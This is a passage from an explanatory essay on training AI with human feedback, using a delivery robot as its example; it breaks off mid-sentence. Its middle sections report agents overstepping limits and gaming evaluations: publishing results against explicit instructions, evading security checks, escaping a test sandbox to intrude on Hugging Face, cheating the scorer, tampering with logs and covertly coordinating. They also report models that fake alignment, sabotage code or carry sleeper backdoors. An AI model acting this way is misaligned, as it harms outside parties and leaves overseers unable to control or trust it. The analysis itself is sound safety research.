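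Wen and colleagues list several ways to help raters: breaking a task into parts, generating tests, having a second model write a critique, and having two models argue opposite sides. They add that most work on these methods didn't test them on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need help most. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which the rater judges behaviour after seeing a simulation of its consequences. A robot's rater might then see the pedestrian stumble a few seconds after the robot has passed, which a two-second clip would leave out.

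Wen and colleagues had less success inspecting the model directly with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe had been almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. Success at detecting planted deception may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect misleading behaviour that arises during training.

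### Good behaviour that stays in the chat window

Now suppose the raters make no mistakes at all. Training maximises an average of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the collection of situations used in training. A policy that gives way to people everywhere and one that gives way only in the situations in $D$ get exactly the same score. Neural networks often do generalise to new situations, but nothing in the formula requires it. Including a few new situations may not help much either. If indoor trips make up 1 per cent of $D$ and the robot blocks people on half of them, its overall record is still 99.5 per cent clean.

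Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment on this problem with language models. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

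The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well when they tested it with similar prompts, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it worked with tools and files. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. The misbehaviour came from rewards for completing tasks, not from the feedback. The feedback removed it only in the kind of situation that the training covered.

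The same experiment offers some of the best evidence that developers can counter the wider misbehaviour. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did using more varied situations in the safety training. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour didn't develop, possibly because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules in general. Since the researchers had supplied the tricks, the experiment doesn't measure how often models learn to cheat without that help.

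Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had earlier produced a more artificial version of the gap between chat tests and behaviour elsewhere by training models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Raters can't mark down an act that never occurs while they are watching, and *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* notes that standard RLHF safety training failed to remove this "sleeper" behaviour.

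### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

By 2026, developers were running agents for hours or days at a time, and some did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built for such work. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for another way to do the task.

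In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for participants to publish their results, and the model did so, getting past restrictions on outside access. This violated its user's explicit instruction and a limit it had no authority to lift. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security check. It disclosed this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so the case did not involve flattery or concealment.

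OpenAI paused its internal use of the model. It concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. This had happened on a much smaller scale with Byrd's simulated trader. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training for this ability produced a model that followed its instructions for longer.

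The company then added a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it did its own grading and gave no figures. In one of the cases it rated low-severity, the model explored, without good reason, other computing resources assigned to the same user, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. Many employers would take that seriously if a human contractor did it.

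In a much worse case earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test left the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke familiar norms against going beyond the job they were given, entering other people's systems without permission, and cheating on a test.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, agents had developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated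 through an unauthorised channel. *Fortune* (2026) had earlier reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

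Developers other than OpenAI also have this problem. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### What the incidents say about human feedback

In these events, agents from leading developers broke norms that almost everyone accepts, but there is no proof that preference feedback was to blame. According to Fortune, OpenAI said the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". That explanation and the effort to fool the scorer suggest that the cause was rewards for completing tasks. Byrd's trader learned something close to spoofing from a reward for profit alone, without any human feedback.

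Rater error is also an unlikely cause, because few people would prefer a clip of an agent breaking into another company's computers. If feedback failed here, it more likely failed to prevent the misbehaviour than encouraged it. The training may have included no comparable situations, or it may have included some but given the norm too little weight relative to the reward for success.

Even this much is uncertain. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The agents were also running with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of a finished product. Their behaviour still caused harm outside the company, so an operator who trains robots this way would need safeguards from the first day of training.

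According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces METR's text, three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and focused mostly on one week of the agents' activity. An investigation like this can establish what the agents did and what reasoning they wrote down, but not which part of their training produced that behavior and reasoning. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

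A developer could learn more by training several copies of one model, some with task rewards alone, some with preference feedback alone and some with both, and running them all through the same long tests. If only the copies trained with task rewards tried to leave the test environment, those rewards would be the likely cause. If adding feedback from chats made no difference but adding feedback from agent tasks did, the problem would be that the chat feedback didn't cover agent tasks, as in the work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The developer could run the tests in an isolated simulation with dummy targets, so that no real company was involved.

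Developers can also learn from such failures without knowing their exact cause. With GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI set aside its expert testers' doubts because trial users liked the model. In 2026 it paused access to its long-running model because limited internal use revealed behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It then built new evaluations from those failures. OpenAI found that models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in actual use, though it published no figures for this either.

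## Who gives the feedback

OpenAI followed its trial users instead of its expert testers when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Every developer who trains models on human feedback has to choose whose judgement to follow, usually long before a release and without outsiders noticing.

For the delivery robot, the choices might look like this:

| Who | Contribution to training | What they know about an encounter |
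|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chooses the raters and writes their instructions | Test results and complaints |
| Contractor | Compares clips and labels breaches | A few seconds of video |
| Customer | Taps a thumb in the app | Whether the soup was hot |
| Reward model or AI judge | Scores all the clips that no person watches | Sensor readings, and the verdicts or rules it works from |
| Pedestrian | None, unless she complains | How close the robot came and how much it frightened her |

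The pedestrian knows most about whether the robot behaved acceptably, and she is the only one with no part in its training.

### Forty contractors

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The contractors wrote answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others.

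Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text for. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because it couldn't legally hire by demographic group. A test like this excludes careful people who disagree with the researchers as well as careless ones.

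Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous demographic survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. Nearly nine in ten had a degree. Roughly three-quarters were under 35 and nobody was 65 or older, so if a group like this rated the robot, no rater would know first-hand what it is like to be eighty on a crowded pavement.

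Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73 per cent of the time. This figure is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose all the contractors had the same taste, but each picked the wrong answer by mistake 16.4 per cent of the time. The chance that two of them agreed would be

$$0.836^2 + 0.164^2 \approx 0.726.$$

Suppose instead that nobody made mistakes, but 16.4 per cent of the contractors always took the opposite view from the rest. The agreement rate would be the same. Collecting more labels would average out mistakes, but if the disagreement came from a consistent minority, it would only confirm which view the majority held. The reward model would then learn the majority's preferences, against those of about one contractor in six. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs many people to judge the same answers, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each judged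 by only one contractor because of the cost.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned only preferences specific to the contractors who trained it. They hired a second set of contractors, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. The second set preferred InstructGPT to the original model about as often as the first set did, and agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time. The researchers also split the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had trained on. The preferences therefore carried over to other contractors, but the new contractors came from the same suppliers as the old ones, so the check gives little evidence about people who would never take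 such a job.

The researchers' instructions may have mattered more than their choice of contractors. During training, they told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A response that clearly explained how to do something dangerous could therefore be ranked above another response in training and below it in the evaluation, even if the contractors' own views stayed the same.

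OpenAI's customers also influenced the feedback, because they supplied most of the prompts used for the rankings. For most of the project, customers got access through a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. The contractors had to guess what each customer wanted, and couldn't see where an answer would be used.

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the contractors, themselves and the customers as the sources of the preferences, but they don't claim that any of these is the right source. They add that the customers don't represent everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone the models affect.

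### Would other raters have answered differently?

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents data that can be used to test whether different people give similar safety labels. The researchers asked 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Most such datasets have three to five raters per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, about 60 per cent of the verdicts were "safe", 33 per cent "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

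In-house safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe, and in only 4 per cent was it the other way round. A cost model trained on the crowd's majority labels would therefore treat about 105 of the 350 conversations as safe, although the company's own experts thought they were unsafe. Majority labels also hide how divided the raters were. If 50 of the 104 remaining raters find a conversation unsafe and 54 find it safe, it is labelled "safe".

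The differences between demographic groups are less clear. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some characteristics affect people's sense of safety more than others, and that raters agree with one another more in some ethnic groups than in others. But which group agrees most depends on the measure. It was Latino raters on a standard index of reliability, and white raters by the share who chose their group's most popular answer. Each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 people, which is few for such comparisons. For some very small groups, the estimates in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of safety ratings, are compatible with a large difference in either direction. This uncertainty is a reason to recruit more people from those groups, since the estimates don't show that they would rate like everybody else.

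Removing careless raters can also change whose views count. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Their published counts imply that this filter removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. The difference may well be due to chance with numbers this small, but a developer who filters raters should check who is left.

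For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, often about the participants' values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one's answers scored higher than the others'.

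The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa, and a third ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this variation is probably noise, since random groups of 100 participants also disagreed a good deal about which model was best.

In a second analysis, closer to a developer's actual decision, Kirk and colleagues drew a small panel of participants, let it pick the model it rated highest, and worked out how well that model would suit everybody else. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. In the American data, a panel of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole population than a representative panel of the same size. A panel of 100 white people did worse than the representative panel for people who weren't white but better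 for the population as a whole, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panel.

No panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model was the favourite of only 45 per cent of the Americans who saw it, usually alongside three others. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and white, Western and educated people were over-represented, so the study may understate how much people disagree about these topics. However, the researchers steered participants towards controversial subjects, and people probably disagree less about everyday ones such as recipes.

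### Preferences that nobody can express

Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't help much if the options they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular answers, raters can choose the best of them, but the data won't show that anybody wanted one that drew on their faith.

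The researchers, most of them at Meta, first measured how much people's preferences vary. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to represent the two ends of a scale and a balanced position between them, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from one of Meta's models. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In all five countries, people's choices spread widely across both scales.

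Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts in English. All of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that their answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. That figure depends on the study's design. The hand-picked answers made the contrasts unusually sharp, and the main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary answer. The lean was also weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional values. The study still shows that people vary much more than the models do.

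This matters for training because raters usually compare answers that developers have sampled from the same model. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time, only 15 per cent of the sets, on average, included one with traditional values. Standard training methods, including DPO, struggled to learn a preference for such answers, even from the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected with 21 different models.

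As a remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and every training method they tried learned the neglected preferences better. They then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

The robot's raters could have the same problem. If the current policy always squeezes past, a wheelchair user can say that leaving her forty centimetres is better than leaving thirty, but she can't choose waiting unless somebody thinks of it and produces a clip.

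### Whom should the car spare?

Preferences about chatbots may be a poor guide to norms about physical danger. The best-known international data on those norms come from the Moral Machine, the online experiment on unavoidable accidents that supplied the answers for Alcaraz's algorithm. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports the main results, which cover about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

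Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. The participants were volunteers who found the website, and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so we can't infer what a typical person in each country thinks, even from 40 million decisions.

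A more basic objection is that choices in these dilemmas are weak evidence of how a vehicle should drive. Hardly any driver has to choose which pedestrian to hit. The norms that protect pedestrians and cyclists apply much earlier, when a driver slows down near a school or leaves a cyclist enough room, and the Moral Machine doesn't cover those situations. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers. The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator often couldn't recognise their own driving style after riding in it, so there is little reason to trust what people predict about an emergency they have only seen as a cartoon.

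The available options skewed the answers here too. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that when people could also choose to have the car treat everyone equally, regardless of age, gender or status, most of them did. The original format had forced people to favour somebody, so an engineer who trained a car on those answers would give it a bias that most people don't want.

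The result about illegal crossing may be more useful. It suggests that people in different places expect different things when somebody steps into the road, which a robot's operator would need to know. But the operator would learn more by watching real crossings in the robot's city and asking people there which encounters were acceptable.

### How much to leave to the rater

Many developers say they want a model that is "helpful, honest and harmless". *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) objects that these words don't settle what counts as helpful, honest or harmless. People disagree about what is harmful, for example, so a rater choosing between two answers has to settle the question somehow. The paper quotes Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), in which the researchers say they mostly let "crowdworkers interpret these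 concepts as they see fit".

They doubt that this captures much of the crowdworkers' own values. A rater in Manila who works for an American company has good reason to give the answer she thinks the company wants. A developer could therefore recruit people from fifty countries and still collect only their guesses about American taste. Poor pay can also distort the labels, because underpaid raters may have a language model do the work. The developer then trains on a model's preferences while believing they are human.

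Raters may also reward the wrong qualities. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which people rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Raters usually judge an answer in isolation, although much of the harm software does depends on who uses it and where.

Developers can reply that they can give raters more guidance than three adjectives. InstructGPT's contractors had training, written instructions and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. At first, the contractors had to say whether an answer was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the answer, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group. The instructions for the final evaluation let raters prefer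 a slightly more harmful answer if it was much more helpful, but not on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow narrowed the questions further.

Detailed instructions are a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. If the robot's raters know that blocking a kerb ramp for more than five seconds is a breach, it hardly matters where they live. But then the developer who wrote the instructions, rather than the contractor, makes the disputed judgement about how long is too long, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues would still ask what entitles the developer to make it.

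Expert raters can raise the same difficulty, depending on what they are expert in. A geriatrician knows better than a crowdworker what a fall can do to an eighty-year-old woman, and the robot's cost model should reflect that. The experts in Aroyo and colleagues' study, however, were the people who wrote the company's rating guidelines. We can't tell from the 34 per cent disagreement whether they overruled the crowd because they spotted real dangers that others missed or because they were applying company policy.

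Outsiders could judge these choices better if they knew more about them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that companies don't normally tell the public who supplied their preference data. Companies also keep changing their models, which makes it very hard to trace the effect of any group of raters. Community Alignment shows that a large company can publish its raters' countries and how it balanced them by age, gender and ethnicity. But Community Alignment is a research dataset, and outsiders would need the same facts about the chatbots people use.

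OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents about how their models should behave. They could also publish a much shorter page about their raters, covering how many there were, how the company chose them, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues published all of this about their raters in 2022.

### The people nobody asks

Suppose the robot's operator meets all these standards by hiring a representative sample of the city as raters, training them well and publishing the details. Two in every hundred raters use a wheelchair. They prefer that the robot wait rather than pass people at forty centimetres, and the other 98 prefer that it pass. The reward model will then predict a 98 per cent preference for passing, and training will make the robot pass, even though wheelchair users bear nearly all of the risk.

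A representative sample of the public therefore differs from a sample of the people a decision affects. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, raters from that minority should be given more weight. A robot also affects people who would never appear in a pool of online raters, such as small children and people with advanced dementia. Their parents or carers would have to speak for them.

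These people are missing partly because feedback comes from those who already have a connection to the company, such as contractors and customers who use its app. The pedestrian may not know which company owns the robot that startled her. Chatbots also affect people who never use them. If a man asks a chatbot for help with a cruel message to his former wife, he can rate the response but she can't.

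In an earlier version of their critique, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that developers should work with the people a system affects, directly or indirectly, to define safety requirements for the setting in which it will operate. They also favour small systems with a limited purpose over general ones. It is hard to see how anyone could list the people a general chatbot affects. This is much easier for a delivery robot, because the operator knows which streets it uses and can find out who else uses them. The operator could put a phone number on the robot's lid, pay wheelchair users and guide-dog owners to rate clips, and film some of them from a pedestrian's point of view instead of the robot's.

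The people who give feedback may want different things from the robot. A blind man may want it to hum loudly enough for him to hear it coming, while a woman whose bedroom is above the pavement would like it to be silent.

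## Combining judgements that disagree

The blind man needs to hear the robot, but the woman who lives above the pavement doesn't want to hear it. If the operator fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons, the model will score either an audible robot or a quiet one higher, even though nobody has decided how to weigh the two people's interests.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 raters would sleep slightly better with a silent robot, which is worth 1 to each of them. The other 40 see poorly and rely on hearing the robot, so silence costs each of them 10. Compared with a humming robot, a silent one changes average welfare by

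$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4.$$

If each rater votes for the robot that suits her, silence gets 60 per cent of the votes. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favour of silence. A robot that started silent half the time would end up silent 60 per cent of the time with a drift penalty of $\lambda = 1$, and 98 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$. The gap would be 0.41 however much silence harmed the 40 raters who voted against it, because a vote records which robot a rater prefers but not by how much.

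Real answers do contain some information about how strong a preference is, because people are less consistent about things that matter little to them. If each rater's votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula with her own gains and losses, the 60 would choose silence only 73 per cent of the time and the 40 would practically always choose the hum, so silence would lose with 44 per cent of the votes. But a rater can at most vote against silence every time, so losses of 10 and 1,000 look the same in the data. If 75 raters had the slight preference instead of 60, silence would win again, even though raters would lose 1.75 on average.

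### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's eyesight, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and the instructions the rater was following, if the developer has mixed data collected under different instructions.

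They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks behaviours by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman. The Borda count of a behaviour $a$ is its average share of the vote against all the behaviours in the set $\mathcal{A}$,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b),$$

where $p(a, b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$, and a behaviour counts as tying with itself. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each behaviour any score.

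With two behaviours, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. Suppose the operator also records a robot with a loud hum, which everybody likes less than the soft one. The 60 raters rank silence first, then the soft hum, then the loud one. The other 40 rank the soft hum first, then the loud one, then silence.

| Behaviour | Against silence | Against soft hum | Against loud hum | Borda count |
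|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Soft hum | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Loud hum | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The soft hum now wins, although nobody has changed her mind and 60 per cent still prefer silence to it. This result protects the people who need to hear the robot, but only by luck. If the third recording had shown a robot that was silent except for a squeaky wheel, and everybody had liked it less than plain silence, silence would have won by 0.70 to 0.43.

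Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider near-copies of answers a particular danger for language models. A model often writes the same answer in many slightly different wordings. The number of near-copies that raters compare may be due to chance in sampling, yet it can change which answer scores highest.

They also describe a routine data-cleaning step that changes the voting rule. Many developers reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks behaviours by how many of these pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. Silence beats both hums, so it would rank first with majority labels. Two operators with identical votes could therefore train robots to behave in opposite ways because one of them treated the minority's votes as noise.

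Better mathematics can't remove this problem entirely. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. They conclude that any method of combining rankings must either let the choice between two options depend partly on people's views of other options, or give some person or small group the power to dictate or veto the outcome. The operator can still choose the voting rule and which behaviours raters see.

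The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If 21 of the 60 raters who want silence pretended to like the soft hum less than the loud one, the soft hum's count would fall to 0.563, just below silence's 0.567. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand this have an incentive to misreport. A contractor paid by the clip has little reason to misreport, but a residents' association or a rival delivery company might have one.

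### Who loses when context is hidden

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a few seconds, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

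If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every behaviour, the learned ranking still generally matches the ranking by average welfare. The learned ranking goes wrong when one behaviour matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. Many norms protect small groups like this, such as the rule about keeping kerb ramps clear. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, however many there are.

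They propose that the reward model should at least detect the disagreement. Their distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each behaviour instead of a single score. In one version, each behaviour gets a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A behaviour whose results against others don't fit any single score ends up with a large spread.

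A test of the idea used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model was not told which criterion each rater had used. It could attribute 0.53 of the variation in scores to the answers themselves, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure for the combined data showed that information was missing.

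The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply in 25 per cent of cases. A distributional model that judged each reply by the very bottom of its range of scores did so in 13 per cent, and it was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these models, so the figures describe only the reward models' choices.

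For the robot, a large spread would be a reason for the operator to find out why people disagree before continuing the training. Choosing automatically by the bottom of the range would be less useful, because both robots upset somebody. The hum might have as wide a range as silence, and the model wouldn't account for the fact that the hum makes some people lose an hour's sleep while silence may put others in hospital.

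### What a fair method should guarantee

Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, judge voting rules by whether they satisfy basic requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one behaviour to another, the reward model must score the preferred behaviour higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority of raters on every pair of behaviours, if the model can represent such a ranking.

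They study linear reward models, which describe each behaviour by a few measured features and multiply each feature by a weight. Training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{a \ne b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\ell(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. Ge and colleagues prove that this method can violate both axioms, as can a wide range of similar methods.

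A reward model can rank two behaviours against the unanimous vote of its raters. In the proof, raters disagree about several pairs of behaviours that differ a lot, and these disputes largely determine the model's weights. All the raters agree about another pair, in which the two behaviours are nearly identical. Because they differ so little, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, and the weights that best fit the disputes happen to put them in the wrong order. In the same way, a robot's reward model could get its weights for speed and noise from a dispute about silent robots, and then rank two similar ways of passing a pedestrian against the wishes of every rater.

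The fault comes from combining this loss with a limited set of features. A reward model that can give any score to any behaviour ranks behaviours as the Borda count does, which always respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues give a voting-based method that satisfies both axioms with linear rewards. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the behaviour with the most majority wins among those that the features allow in that position. It never contradicts a unanimous vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) reports an algorithm that breaks the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real data.

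Neither axiom takes account of how much people gain or lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio they call distortion, which is the highest average welfare that any policy could have achieved, divided by the average welfare of the policy that training produced. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means that people got a third of what was possible. They put each person's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula individually, with a number $\beta$ for how reliably their votes reflect their interests. If each rater answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

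$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$.

Their proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose that 20 per cent of people get a welfare of 1 from one behaviour and nothing from any other. The remaining 80 per cent get 0.1 from each of the other behaviours and nothing from that one. With $\beta = 5$, the minority votes for its behaviour almost every time, while the majority votes against it only 62 per cent of the time, so the vote is almost exactly tied. The minority's behaviour gives an average welfare of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nobody can tell from the votes which behaviour is the valuable one. With many behaviours to choose from, any method that relies on these votes will probably miss it.

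Ordinary RLHF can do much worse than this minimum. With a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. The example behind this result depends on raters mostly judging behaviours that the robot is unlikely to use, so an operator can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of behaviours the robot might choose.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum. It uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. However, if the raters in the table voted without errors, this method would choose silence, which wins both of its contests by 60 to 40. The method's guarantee applies to average welfare when votes are noisy in a particular way, and a policy with high average welfare can still seriously harm a few people.

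### When everyone agrees on what is unsafe

People who want different things from a robot may still agree that it mustn't run anybody over. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract such shared prohibitions from comparisons in which raters also pursue their own goals. They assume that each rater's reward has two parts,

$$r(s, a, z) = r_{\text{user}}(s, a, z) + r_{\text{share}}(s, a),$$

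where $z$ is the rater's hidden context. The shared part is $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero for any other.

Lin and Brown prove that if $K$ is large enough, a single reward model with unlimited data will rank every safe course of action above every unsafe one. The condition is

$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps. Take a course of 64 steps in which a rater's own goals are worth between −1 and 1 per step. Her goals can favour an unsafe course over a safe one by at most $64 - (-64) = 128$. If a single unsafe act costs more than 128, she will always prefer the safe course, and so will everybody else. The Borda count respects unanimity, so the reward model will agree with them.

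The rest of the ranking is still open to dispute, and a group that supplies enough of the data can determine all of it. With $T$ possible courses of action, a group's share of the data is certain to be enough if it exceeds

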